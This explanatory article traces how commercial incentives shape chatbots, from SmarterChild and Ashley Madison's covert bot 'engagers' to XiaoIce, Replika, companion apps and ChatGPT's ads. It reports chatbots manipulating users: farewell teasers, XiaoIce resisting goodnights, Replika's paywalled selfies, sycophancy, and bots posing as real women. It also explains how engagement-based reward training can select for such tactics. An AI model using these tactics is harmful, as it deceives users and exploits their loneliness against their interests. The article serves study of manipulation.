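# Commercial incentives and manipulation in chatbots, from scripted sales bots to AI companions

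## How chatbots make money and what counts as manipulation

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in text or speech. Companies have used chatbots since the early 2000s to sell products, get users to upgrade to paid plans and keep people talking. Most newer chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to write by processing huge amounts of text.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) opens with an exchange on a companion app, a product sold mainly as a friend, partner or character to talk to. The user says it is time to head out, and the bot replies that this is okay, but that it wants to say one more thing before the user goes. A friend might say the same at the door, but the company behind the bot usually earns more if the conversation continues. Whether the reply is manipulation depends on why the program produced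 it and how it affects the user.

### What each source of income pays for

Companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases. Assistants, meaning general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT sold mainly for help with tasks, earn money in some of the same ways. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also sells to businesses and charges developers by usage, according to its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

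Advertisers pay for attention, so a chatbot that carries ads needs many people having many conversations, preferably about things they might buy. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and that nearly 100 million, or roughly one in twelve, were paying. According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief said in early December 2026 that ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $3 billion a year. The rate was $2 billion before the holidays. The $3 billion figure followed the Cyber Monday shopping spike, so it projects an unusually good short period over a full year.

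A chatbot company that sells subscriptions makes money when people sign up and don't cancel. The time they spend chatting affects revenue less directly. Someone who chats all day on a flat monthly fee pays no more than someone who chats once a week, and costs the company more in computing. The company still has a reason to want people to chat often, since frequent users are presumably slower to cancel.

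Marketers call it a conversion when a user does what the seller wants, usually buying or signing up. An upsell persuades an existing user to pay for more. For example, when OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT's free tier, it said users who disliked them could upgrade to a more expensive plan, or turn the ads off and stay on the free plan with fewer free messages. Retention is the share of users who come back in a given period, and churn is the share who leave for good. Lifetime value is the total a company expects to earn from a user before they leave, so lower churn raises it.

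In-app purchases create a different incentive, to encourage small, repeated payments. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines five popular companion apps and finds virtual currencies in all of them. Users buy coins with real money and spend them on things such as clothes for a character or better images. The coins make it harder for users to see how much money they have spent, and tend to leave them with a small balance they can use only by continuing to play. One of the apps, Linky, gives out free coins every day on the same screen that offers the subscription, so users see the offer whenever they collect the coins.

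A chatbot's owner who charges a commission earns only when a sale goes through, so revenue depends on the conversion rate. *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026) reports that Walmart offered about 200,000 products through ChatGPT's Instant Checkout from November 2025 and then ended the trial. Conversion inside the chat had been about three times lower than when users clicked through to Walmart's own site. OpenAI has since tried again with a wallet that lets its agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, complete purchases with the user's approval (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, OpenAI, 2026). It currently takes no cut of those purchases, according to a CNBC report cited in *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (Owen, 2026). The wallet therefore gives OpenAI little direct reason to push one purchase over another unless it starts charging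 a fee.

Engagement is the loosest of these terms. It means measured use, such as messages sent, minutes spent or days active. Companies can get these figures from their servers within hours, whereas lifetime value takes months to show, so they often use engagement as a proxy for the other measures. It can also be misleading. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps have sessions as long as those on gaming platforms but still lose many of their users over time.

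### Persuasion, deception, manipulation and dark patterns

All of this gives companies reasons to influence people, as every shop has. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes persuasion, coercion and manipulation mostly by what the person being influenced knows. If she knows that someone is trying to influence her and meaningfully assents, it is persuasion. If she knows but doesn't assent, and has been left with only one acceptable option, it is coercion. Manipulation bypasses her judgment, often without her noticing and often against her interests.

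Deception is narrower than manipulation. A deceiver intends to make someone believe something the deceiver thinks is false. This doesn't require a lie. Carroll and colleagues give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. They treat deception as one form of manipulation, since a person can also manipulate people without giving them a false belief, for instance by playing on their guilt.

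A dark pattern is a design that steers users to the designer's benefit at the users' expense. Rauh and colleagues use a definition from earlier research that applies "regardless of designer intent". This matters for chatbots because Carroll and colleagues describe dark patterns as mostly hand-made. A designer who puts a huge "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X" can probably foresee the effect, but a chatbot may produce a manipulative sentence that nobody designed. It can also be hard to decide what counts as a dark pattern. Rauh's annotators disagreed about 11 of the 89 app features that fitted none of their prepared categories, including a character's message of thanks after a purchase.

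Carroll and colleagues propose looking for incentive, intent, covertness and harm, rather than offering a single definition of manipulation. These four can serve as tests. For example, suppose a woman who uses the free version of an assistant, and reached its message limit once last month, asks whether to take the $10 plan. An honest sales reply would be that the plan removes the limit, that she reached it once, and that the plan is worth buying if she expects to write more. A dishonest reply would be that the discount ends tonight and that people on the free plan tend to lose their work, when there is no discount and the free plan deletes nothing.

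A behavior meets the incentive test if it raises the reward the system receives in training. If the company trained the assistant to win upgrades, both replies meet the test, and the dishonest one may have a stronger incentive if it sells better.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behavior serves some objective. This claims less about the system's mind than the word "intent" usually suggests. One way to test for intent is to change the consequences of a behavior and see whether the system adapts. The fake deadline was a means to an end if the bot switches to some other pressure when the deadline stops producing sales, but not if the deadline appeared once, by chance. The honest bot could also show intent under this test, because it too might adjust its pitch. Carroll and colleagues add that this definition does not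 relieve the designers of responsibility.

The replies differ in covertness, the degree to which the woman is unaware of how the system is trying to change what she does. The honest reply gives her the price and the facts, and she can see that it is a sales pitch. The dishonest reply hides that the deadline is a sales tactic. Disclosure helps only if it reveals what is being hidden. A company can tell users that they are talking to a machine, that an item is sponsored, or that the bot means to persuade them, but a label saying "AI" doesn't reveal that a deadline is fake. Researchers can't easily measure covertness by asking people about it, since the question itself can prompt a yes.

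Carroll and colleagues review a definition under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it. The dishonest reply leads the woman to pay $10 a month to remove a limit she rarely reaches, while the honest one probably leaves her no worse off. But it is hard to know what would have happened if the bot had sent nothing, because people change their minds and habits anyway. It is also unclear whether manipulation has to be harmful. Changing the default on an organ-donor form works through inertia, and many people think it does good.

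The incentive doesn't separate the honest reply from the dishonest one, and intent may not either. Covertness and harm do separate them, but both depend on facts about the user that a transcript may not contain. The farewell line is a harder case than the fake deadline because it contains no claim that anyone could check. The incentive behind it is clear, but one message can't establish intent. The best evidence against the line comes from experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, in which people kept typing after such lines out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

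### How a commercial goal gets into a reply

Older chatbots worked from scripts. The program looked for a keyword or a button press, found the matching rule and sent the reply stored under it. A person had written each reply, including any meant to make the user feel guilty.

A language model has no such store. It takes the conversation so far, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It initially learns these probabilities from human writing, which contains many examples of people manipulating each other. Carroll and colleagues call imitation of this material the simplest way for manipulation to arise in a language model. Filtering out such material is hard because manipulation can be subtle.

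Companies then usually train the model further to give replies that people rate highly. They collect ratings or comparisons from people and train a second program, the reward model, to predict them. For a conversation *x* and a reply *y*, the reward model gives a score *r(x, y)*. The chatbot writes many replies, and the training adjusts its probabilities to make replies with a high *r* more likely, normally with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This is called reinforcement learning. Instead of retraining the chatbot, a company can have it draft several replies and send the one with the highest score. The procedure works equally well if *r* predicts something other than ratings, such as whether the user will write again or buy.

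Suppose that *r* predicts whether the user sends another message, and that the chatbot usually answers a goodbye with a goodbye but sometimes, by chance, with a teaser. If 5 in 100 users write back after a goodbye and 15 in 100 after a teaser, the teaser scores three times as high. Training then makes teasers more common, even though nobody asked for them and perhaps nobody at the company has read one. Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with a causal diagram. If a path in the diagram runs from the system's action through a person's state to the system's reward, the system has an incentive to change that state, though it may not learn to do so if it has too little data or training.

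The period over which a system is scored also matters. No system can get a person addicted in a single step, but one that is rewarded over months may have time to. Carroll and colleagues note that recommendation platforms adopted longer-term measures partly to get rid of clickbait, but these measures also allow slower manipulation that is harder to detect. Even a company that never uses reinforcement learning can produce the same effect through A/B tests, in which random groups of live users get different versions of a product. If the company repeatedly keeps the version that retains more users, it selects for whatever retains them, which can include manipulation.

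A commercial goal can therefore enter through the training score. It can also enter through the instructions that the operator gives the model before the conversation starts, which the user usually can't see. An instruction to mention the premium plan changes the bot's replies at once, without any training, and in this case somebody did write the goal down. The goal can also be built into the app around the model, through its notifications, subscription screens and ads. ChatGPT's advertising works at this level. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a separate language-model system that interprets what the user wants over several turns, runs an auction and places the sponsored item.

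In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that ads would not influence the answers and that it does "not optimize for time spent". If OpenAI kept that promise strictly, the advertising goal would shape the app but not the chatbot's instructions or training score. Users can't check this from the screen. A training score can also go wrong without any advertiser. In 2025 an update made ChatGPT too agreeable, a fault that researchers call sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. OpenAI said in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had withdrawn the update and changed how it used feedback.

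### Does long use show that people value the product?

People in the industry and their critics disagree about what the same usage figures mean. There is a serious case for reading them as a sign of value, because adults who return to a product every day and pay for it every month know more about their own lives than an outside researcher does. Some of the benefits also have experimental support. De Freitas and colleagues, who are not defenders of the industry, cite earlier work in which talking to a companion bot eased loneliness. OpenAI takes a version of this view. It counts daily, weekly and monthly return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to", and argues that people who get real help will stay subscribed. It doesn't apply the argument to time spent, since less time in the product often means that it worked.

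Critics answer that people can use a product more while benefiting less. Carroll and colleagues imagine a recommender that draws someone into a long video series, which the person keeps watching because of the hours already spent on it. In a usage log, that person would look like a satisfied viewer. Return visits are also weak evidence of benefit if a daily coin reward or a worried message from a character prompted them. Even payment is uncertain evidence, because some people may still be paying only because they haven't found out how to cancel. Rauh and colleagues found that four of the five apps they studied were unclear about how to unsubscribe.

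The critics' argument shows that engagement is weak evidence of benefit, but not that benefit is low. For many users, both may be high. Telling these cases apart requires measuring benefit separately from use. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would like to spend on a service next month, and afterwards whether they approve of how it changed them. Companies are in the best position to ask these questions, but acting on some of the answers would lose them money.

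## Scripted bots that sold products and held attention, 1966 to 2016

ELIZA, the first well-known chatbot, did not sell anything. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described it in 1966. It followed scripts made of keywords and sentence templates, and the most famous script imitated a psychotherapist. If someone typed that they were unhappy, the program found the keyword, changed "I am" to "you are" and returned the statement as a question. If it found no keyword, it sent a stock phrase asking the person to go on.

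Weizenbaum was troubled that people confided in the program so readily. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. This single anecdote suggests that people can treat a machine as a confidant even when they know what it is.

The commercial bots of the next fifty years mostly used the same method. The surviving records of them are founders' memories, interviews in the trade press, leaked company emails and a government lawsuit. These can show what a company wanted from a bot and how it expected to make money, but they contain little about how the bots affected users, because hardly anyone compared people who had chatted with a bot with similar people who hadn't.

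### SmarterChild and the users who wanted to chat

According to *SmarterChild*, a history published by the Computer History Museum (Hsu, 2025), Timothy Kay, Robert Hoffer and Peter Levitan founded ActiveBuddy in January 2000. Their bot SmarterChild went live on AOL Instant Messenger (AIM) in June 2001. Users added it to their buddy lists, where it appeared alongside their friends. Kay expected people to ask it for stock quotes, sports scores and the weather.

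Like other scripted bots, SmarterChild matched keywords to prewritten replies, and it also stored details such as the user's name. If a word was ambiguous, it asked for clarification, such as whether "Java" meant the coffee, the island or the programming language. When it couldn't interpret a message, it could turn the message back into a question, as ELIZA had. ActiveBuddy's writers included schoolteachers, book publishers and a rock musician, and the engineers made a simple programming language that let the writers add replies without technical training.

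ActiveBuddy soon found that 97% of users, many of them teenagers, were just chatting for fun, which the company classified as "inane chat". The rock musician spent a weekend writing comebacks to swearwords, which helped make the bot popular. A user who swore at SmarterChild had to apologize before it would talk again. Writing in VentureBeat in 2016, Hoffer remembered that traffic jumped at 3 p.m. Eastern time, when children on the East Coast got home from school, and again at 6 p.m., when children on the West Coast did. He attributed this to loneliness, and wrote that the engineers then tuned their software for conversation.

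The traffic pattern suggests that the visitors were schoolchildren, but it can't show why they came. *Virtual Elves*, an article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, reported that the logs held millions of "I love you" messages, and joked that lonely adults might have sent them instead of children.

Estimates of SmarterChild's audience vary widely. *ActiveBuddy Retires SmarterChild on AIM* (Woods, 2002) reports the lowest, from Steve Klein, then ActiveBuddy's chief executive: 8 million screen names by May 2002, more than a million users a week and well over 4.5 million messages a day. Hsu cites Shawn Carolan, an investor in Apple's assistant Siri, for a peak of over 17 million users and a billion queries a month, or about 33 million a day. Hoffer claimed 30 million people on the buddy list and hundreds of millions of messages a day. Some of the gap comes from counting different things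 at different dates. One person could have several screen names, and a bot stays on a buddy list long after the last chat. Klein's numbers are probably the safest for 2002, since he gave them while the bot was running, though he too had a product to promote.

### Bots for record labels, a magazine and a cookie maker

ActiveBuddy offered SmarterChild as a free demonstration and made most of its money by building bots for other businesses and licensing its software. One of the first bots it built for a business, GooglyMinotaur, promoted Radiohead's album *Amnesiac* for Capitol Records in June 2001. It offered games, contests and information about the band, with links to online shops that sold the record, according to MediaPost's *Instant Messaging*.

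Warner Bros. Records wanted to make an unknown 14-year-old singer, Lindsay Pagano, famous before her first album came out. Its chatbot, LindsayBuddy, answered questions about her favorite food, played hangman and gave horoscopes. MarketingSherpa's *Teens Send 25 Million Messages to Warner Bros. Records Instant Messaging Ad* (2001) printed a sample conversation. The bot first named ActiveBuddy as its maker, then called Pagano "my friend". When the user asked when the album was due, it gave the date and offered to sell the single. Users could see that it was a machine and easily guess whom it was promoting. But the friendship was made up, and ActiveBuddy's copywriters had specialist knowledge of how teenagers typed to each other.

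Within 60 days, 430,000 people had added LindsayBuddy, and it was averaging about 16,700 visits a day, with about 21 messages per visit. MarketingSherpa took the single's sales of 42,000 copies as proof that the campaign brought in money. But AOL had also used the song in a television commercial in which two girls chatted about Pagano, and the single was already in the top ten of one sales chart before AOL began promoting the bot. The bot's effect on sales therefore can't be separated from the commercial's.

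*ELLEgirl*, a magazine for teenagers, went further in presenting its bot as a friend. It launched ELLEgirlBuddy in February 2002 to attract website visitors and magazine subscribers. According to ClickZ's *IM Marketing Picks up Steam*, the bot's persona was a 16-year-old with a family, a home in San Francisco and a teenager's spelling. Judy Koutsky, who oversaw the site, said that girls who talked to the bot were "also talking to a friend", and credited this personality for its success. She said more than half of the girls came back.

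Koutsky also credited the bot with an 83% rise in the website's traffic from January to February. The bot had been running for only the last ten days of February, so either its effect was enormous or the rise had another cause. The interview is much better evidence of intent than of effect. A manager openly told the marketing press that the bot worked because teenagers experienced it as a friend, and that the magazine measured its success in return visits and subscriptions.

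Keebler, which makes cookies and crackers, first tried advertising inside SmarterChild. When users asked about the football season, they also got a link to a sweepstakes for Cheez-It crackers. According to ActiveBuddy, 6.5% of the links shown in a September test drew a click, more than three times the usual rate for Cheez-It's marketing emails (Naraine, 2001, *Keebler Catches IM Marketing Fever*). ActiveBuddy was considering charging advertisers by the click. Anna Murray, whose marketing firm worked for Keebler, told Dr. Dobb's that the rate fell to 3% in the wider rollout, not far above the 2.5% that Naraine gives as the industry's figure for emails to rented lists. The rate may have fallen because the novelty wore off.

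The test still persuaded Keebler to pay for its own bot. Murray's firm used ActiveBuddy's software to build RecipeBuddie, which played a perky suburban cook named Becky. Becky picked from more than 700 recipes and mentioned Keebler products. When the magazine's reporter asked for Middle Eastern food, the bot sent a recipe for a falafel sandwich, followed a second later by a slogan for Vanilla Wafers and a link to Keebler's site. The ad was clumsy, but anyone could recognize it as one. ActiveBuddy charged by the session for marketing bots like this one, so it now earned more when people chatted more often.

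### Why ActiveBuddy failed

In July 2002 ActiveBuddy took SmarterChild off AIM, its largest network. Klein told Woods that the bot had become a distraction, because the company had to assign people to monitor it and felt responsible for 8 million users it had never meant to serve. It was also more popular than the bots that clients paid for, including one for the new Austin Powers film.

Hoffer blamed the investors. He said that the venture capital firm behind ActiveBuddy took control of the board and pushed for revenue too early, that most of the executives left, and that the company treated SmarterChild as a demonstration for businesses that might want customer service bots. He was a founder defending his creation, so he had a reason to blame others, but his account fits with Hsu's, in which ActiveBuddy struggled to make any money from SmarterChild. Users paid nothing, and a person had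 to write the replies for every new topic.

Customer service paid better. Comcast, the cable company, bought a support bot for its website in a deal Hsu calls lucrative. But Comcast didn't let ActiveBuddy reveal whose technology it was, which made it harder to win other customers. eBay tested a bot that answered users' questions and also promoted its merchants. Companies presumably use support bots mainly to save on staff, so they gain when conversations are short. Microsoft bought ActiveBuddy in 2006 according to Hsu, or in 2007 for $46 million according to Hoffer, who says Microsoft shelved the technology in 2009.

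The idea of a bot as a friend outlasted the company. In the following decade, the companion bots XiaoIce and Replika offered conversation itself as the product.

### The women who weren't there

Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, let men join, search and receive messages for free, but charged them to reply. It had far too few women, and the company used software to stand in for some of those missing. In December 2016, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued the site's owner. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), men had created nearly 15.8 million of the site's 19 million American profiles.

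Ashley Madison's work began with fake profiles. The FTC alleged that staff made them from the details and photographs of real members who had not used their accounts for a year or more. Hackers published the company's emails in 2015, and Gizmodo's *The Fembots of Ashley Madison* quotes many of them. Staff called the profiles "angels". In one email, a manager reports that 500 are finished for India and sets deadlines for other countries. In another, an employee asks whether the same photo can appear in two states, and a colleague says no because members travel and might notice.

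Programs that the company called engagers then used these profiles to contact men. Annalee Newitz, a journalist who read the leaked code, described them in Gizmodo's *Ashley Madison Code Shows More Women, and More Bots*. An engager started a chat with a random choice from about thirty openers, many of them repeats of "hi" and "hello", along with "u busy?" and "anybody home? lol". In comments in the code, programmers called for an engager in every state that had non-paying men, and for random start times so that the bots would not all appear at once. Bots had sent mail to about 20 million of the 31 million men in the database and had opened chats with about 11 million.

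A man who wanted to answer had to buy credits in packages that cost $60 to $290. BGR quotes Newitz's finding, from company emails, that 80% of first purchases came from men who were trying to contact a bot or read a message from one. That doesn't mean the bots caused 80% of the sales, because some of the men would have paid to write to somebody else, and there were so many bots that a man's first message was quite likely to come from one.

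Better evidence on this point comes from Canada, where the company switched the engagers off in early 2011 and on again 14 months later. Gizmodo's *One Chart That Shows How Much Money Ashley Madison Made Using Bots* published leaked emails from April 2012 in which revenue and the conversion rate both fell when the bots stopped and rose when they returned. Monthly revenue went from about $60,000 to $110,500. This is closer to an experiment than anything else in the early record, because the change went both ways. Still, it covers only one country and what the company earned there, and the bots could have been back for two months at most when the emails were written. It also had no comparison group and lacked the random assignment used in later field experiments on sales bots.

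Users had little chance of knowing they were talking to bots. The FTC's complaint describes the bots' messages as indistinguishable from those of real members. *The Rise of Speculative Devices* (Light, 2016) found a partial disclosure in the company's terms and conditions, which ran to more than 10,000 words. The terms never used the word "bot", but they did say that some profiles were there for entertainment and to encourage use of the service, and that these profiles were "NOT conspicuously identified as such". The welcome page promised "100% like-minded people".

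The terms also promised that bots would write only to non-paying guests, but Newitz found code for a bot aimed at men who had paid for a "guaranteed affair", a package that offered a refund if they met nobody in three months. To qualify, a man had to keep sending messages and virtual gifts, which Light calculated used up well over half of the credits he had bought.

Ashley Madison confirmed in July 2016 that it had used bots, according to Morris (2016) in *Ashley Madison Used Chatbots to Lure Cheaters, Then Threatened to Expose Them*. The company said it had stopped using them in the United States in 2014, but a report it commissioned from Ernst & Young found that they were still contacting some American users until late 2015, according to IBTimes UK's *Ashley Madison parent company Avid Life Media facing 'fembot' investigation*. The FTC (2016) described the profiles as "designed to convert"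 users into paying members. In December 2016, the company settled with the FTC and a group of states for $1.6 million, about 3% of the site's American revenue for 2015. The settlement also covered the company's poor data security. As Fortune (2016) noted, the company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so no court ruled on them.

The FTC had already settled a similar case in 2014 with a British dating company whose computer-generated "virtual cupids" led users to upgrade, according to the law firm Kelley Drye. The company paid over $600,000.

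Of the early bots, the engagers come closest to meeting all four tests that Carroll and colleagues propose. The company had an incentive, its emails and code show intent, it hid the bots from users, and men paid for conversations with women who did not exist. The total harm is still hard to estimate, because many people wrote to Newitz that they had met real partners on the site, and Light points out that some men may have enjoyed the flirting for its own sake. Leaked records are also easy to misread. Newitz withdrew an early estimate of how few real women used the site after learning that the database columns behind it recorded bot activity.

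### A doll that liked Disney

My Friend Cayla was an internet-connected doll that answered children's questions. In December 2016 a group of consumer organizations complained to the FTC about it, mainly because it recorded children's speech. The complaint also called the doll's remarks about Disney deceptive product placement. The maker, Genesis Toys, had programmed in dozens of phrases about Disney films and theme parks, according to Fortune's *Privacy Groups Claim These Popular Dolls Spy on Kids* (2016). Cayla told children that its favorite movie was *The Little Mermaid* and that it loved going to Disneyland.

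It is unclear whether anyone paid for the phrases. Education Week (2016) could not establish that Genesis had any agreement with Disney, and the complaint asked the FTC to find out. If there was no deal, a writer may have included the phrases because they thought a little girl would like them. One mother told Education Week that her daughter had brought up Disney herself after a family trip, and that the conversation "didn't feel like it was product placement".

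Her remark is weak evidence, since good product placement isn't supposed to feel like advertising. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, argued that the toy didn't disclose the placement and that young children would struggle to recognize it as advertising. A label would hardly help a child who can't yet tell a friend's enthusiasm from an advertiser's. EPIC (2017), one of the complainants, reported that the FTC promised to review the filing carefully and that Walmart, Toys "R" Us and shops across Europe had stopped selling the toys named in it. The complaint doesn't measure whether children who owned the doll asked for more Disney products.

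### Sales bots on Messenger

In April 2016 Facebook opened its Messenger app to bots written by other companies. At the launch, Mark Zuckerberg demonstrated a bot that took orders for the florist 1-800-Flowers. Customers knew whose bot it was because the conversation carried the company's name. Many of the new bots relied more on buttons than on conversation. A customer ordering flowers tapped buttons to choose an occasion, a bouquet and a delivery date, much as on a website.

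Messenger probably appealed to sellers mainly because, once a customer had started a conversation, the company could write again later, within Facebook's rules, and its messages would appear among those from friends. ActiveBuddy had wanted the same position on the buddy list fifteen years earlier.

Hoffer thought the new bots had lost something over the intervening years. He compared most of them to Dory, the forgetful fish in *Finding Nemo*, because they couldn't connect one message to the next. By then he was advising companies on technology, so he had a professional interest in saying companies needed better bots. But forgetting is less of a problem in a florist's bot than it would be in a companion, since a customer uses the florist's bot for only a few minutes.

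### What needed no machine intelligence

None of the sales techniques in these cases required a program that understood language. A keyword could trigger an offer, as a mention of football did for the crackers. A writer who knew how teenagers type could give a bot the personality of a friend. Ashley Madison made men feel wanted with a stolen photograph, the word "hi" and a random delay, and put a payment page behind the reply button. Sometimes it didn't need a conversation. Light opened an account there for research, hid the profile, and wrote in it that he was gay and not looking for anyone. In about three months, the system sent him 75 messages encouraging him to contact women.

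Keeping up the illusion was harder. The bot for men who had bought the guaranteed affair chatted briefly, urged them to spend credits and passed them to an outside "affiliate", which Newitz thought was probably a real person. The fake profiles were also slow to make. In a 2013 email the chief executive, Noel Biderman, complained that an attempt to automate them had failed and that hourly workers were claiming a "creativity" block. The company needed bots in 31 languages and struggled to find people to write for them.

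Language models remove most of that cost because they can write a profile or keep flirting in any major language. They also leave less evidence. Newitz could print the engagers' opening lines because a programmer had typed them into a file.

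## Companion apps and AI assistants as businesses, 2014 to 2026

Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in May 2014, on messaging apps such as WeChat. Its main purpose was to keep people company, though it also gained practical skills. Earlier companies had mostly used conversation to deliver something else, such as a recipe, a record or a dating subscription. XiaoIce's designers gave it the personality of an affectionate 18-year-old girl and judged it by how long people kept talking to it.

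### XiaoIce and turns per session

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, call their measure of success conversation-turns per session, or CPS. A turn is roughly one message and its reply, so for any set of conversations:

CPS = total number of turns ÷ number of sessions

The designers aimed for the highest expected CPS, which they estimated by averaging over millions of active users, typically for one to six months. They describe a conversation as a series of decisions. At each turn the program chooses a skill, such as small talk or recommending a song, and then a reply, and the user's response supplies the reward. The best policy is the one with the highest expected CPS. The team looked for it largely by trial and error, adding almost one new skill a week.

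The first version of XiaoIce averaged 5 turns per session. The average rose to 19 in August 2015 and 23 a year later, and was still 23 in July 2018. In the team's own user study, the figure for conversations between humans was 9. XiaoIce's average comes only from people who chose to talk to it, so the comparison doesn't show that it was better company than a friend. Microsoft also counted 660 million "active users" by 2018, but these were people who had subscribed to the bot, which is closer to being on SmarterChild's buddy list than to chatting every week.

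Averaging over months was partly a precaution against tricks that prolong a single conversation. Zhou and colleagues point out that a bot can do this by replying "I don't understand, what do you mean?", but that few people will return to a bot that does. They also added skills that shortened sessions by finishing tasks quickly, because they expected these to win users' trust. Averaging over months guards against tactics that users get tired of, but not against those that keep someone talking for months without doing them any good.

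The sample chats show that the difference is hard to tell. In one, a user who recently broke up with her boyfriend says good night after a tiring wait for a late train, and XiaoIce replies that it isn't sleepy yet. They exchange more than a dozen further messages, during which she says good night again and XiaoIce answers that it is almost time for good morning. The designers present this as a success because the bot comforted her and helped her regain her confidence, and perhaps it did. In another chat, XiaoIce recommends a good night's sleep and tells the user to go ahead, but it also mentions a pop idol, and they end up discussing him instead.

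Microsoft set one limit that worked against its own target. The longest conversation on record had lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes, with 7,151 turns, and the company introduced a 30-minute timeout "for the sake of the user's health". An earlier paper, *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), had concluded that high CPS and long sessions "demonstrate the value of XiaoIce to users in their daily lives". Critics of engagement dispute this inference from use to benefit.

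### Replika charges for romance

XiaoIce also ran customer service bots and characters for other businesses. Luka, the chatbot company behind Replika, asked Replika's users to pay. Replika began as a memorial to Roman Mazurenko, who was killed by a car in Moscow in November 2015. His friend Eugenia Kuyda, who ran Luka, built a bot from his text messages. Luka released Replika to the public in 2017 as a companion that got to know its user through conversation.

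Text chat with a Replika "friend" was free. By early 2023, a subscription of $69.99 a year let users make the bot a romantic partner and unlocked voice calls and erotic role play. Luka said at the time that about 250,000 of its 2 million users were paying, which would bring in roughly $17.5 million a year at the annual price. Some free users reported that their Replika sent them blurred, suggestive selfies that they could see clearly only if they subscribed. The bot's affectionate messages led directly to the payment page, much as the fake women's messages had on Ashley Madison, although Replika's users knew they were talking to software.

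In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the developer of Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children. Around the same time, users everywhere found that their Replika partners changed the subject when a conversation turned sexual. Luka had recently advertised the app's sexual side on social media. Many users wrote that their partner's personality had disappeared, and the moderators of Replika's Reddit forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. In late March, Luka restored the old version for users who had joined before February 1.

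The people who posted were probably the most upset, so we can't infer from the forum how a typical user felt. But the episode shows that a company can change a companion app overnight for reasons that have nothing to do with its users, and that some of them will grieve. It also shows that customers can put commercial pressure on the company. Luka restored the feature for existing customers, who could cancel, but not for new ones, since they hadn't lost anything.

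### The companion apps multiply

Language models made it cheap to build a companion app. By mid-2025 the analytics firm Appfigures had counted 337 that were earning money, 128 of them launched that year. Users spent about $82 million on these apps through the app stores in the first half of the year, and the top tenth of the apps took nearly nine-tenths of the revenue. These figures exclude payments on the companies' own websites. Even so, most of the apps were presumably earning very little, and a user who got bored could easily try another.

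The larger apps make money in different ways. Character.AI, which has since gone bankrupt, let users create characters for others to talk to. From 2023 it charged $9.99 a month for faster replies and priority access, and it later showed ads to people who didn't pay. Chai limited free messages and charged for more, so users were most likely to see the offer during an absorbing conversation. It also trained its models for engagement. Talkie, from the Chinese company MiniMax, combined ads and subscriptions with character cards that users collect. PolyBuzz sells subscriptions and coins.

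How a company makes money affects what it wants from a conversation. A message limit makes money from people who can't bear to stop, unlike a flat fee for convenience such as Character.AI's. Ads make money from the time people spend chatting, even if they never pay.

### ChatGPT gets ads

Advertising came later to AI assistants. The State of Brand, a marketing site, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called ads "a last resort" in 2024, and that the company later recruited advertising managers from Google and Meta. On December 2, 2025, Altman declared a "code red" that halted work on ads, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US*. On January 16, 2026, OpenAI confirmed its plans for ads, and it began showing them to American users on February 9.

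ChatGPT's first advertisers had to commit at least $200,000 and paid $60 per thousand ad views. In May, OpenAI let smaller businesses buy ads themselves. It aimed for $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). Over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns by October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number at 20,000 in late August. OpenAI counted 89 countries with ChatGPT ads, while The Information counted 83.

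OpenAI will probably still miss its goal for 2026. Ad revenue was running at $1 billion a year at the end of August and $3 billion a year in early December. Even if ads had earned at the August rate from February through August and at the December rate for the rest of the year, the total for 2026 would be about $1.6 billion. A company that is behind on its revenue goal has a reason to show more ads or make them more effective. Calling ads "a last resort" was never a promise, and running a free chatbot for hundreds of millions of people is expensive. Still, the remark was a poor guide, because the company was selling ads less than two years later.

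Advertisers' early results look good, though most of the evidence comes from firms that sell or measure ads. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less per new customer on ChatGPT than on its search ads. That figure depends on a formula for crediting sales to ads, and some of those customers might have joined anyway. A result for the wellness brand Dose is more informative because it estimates the purchases that the ads caused, and 67% of these came from new customers.

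### What separates the ads from the answers

OpenAI puts ads below ChatGPT's answers, labels them as sponsored and says they never affect what ChatGPT writes. Only adults on the Free plan or Go, the cheapest paid plan, see them. At the launch, OpenAI said it would not show ads to users it knows or predicts to be under 18, or near topics such as health, mental health and politics. These rules still allow a weight-loss company to advertise below a recipe, for example. In October 2026, OpenAI added picture ads, which appear while ChatGPT generates an image for the user (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026).

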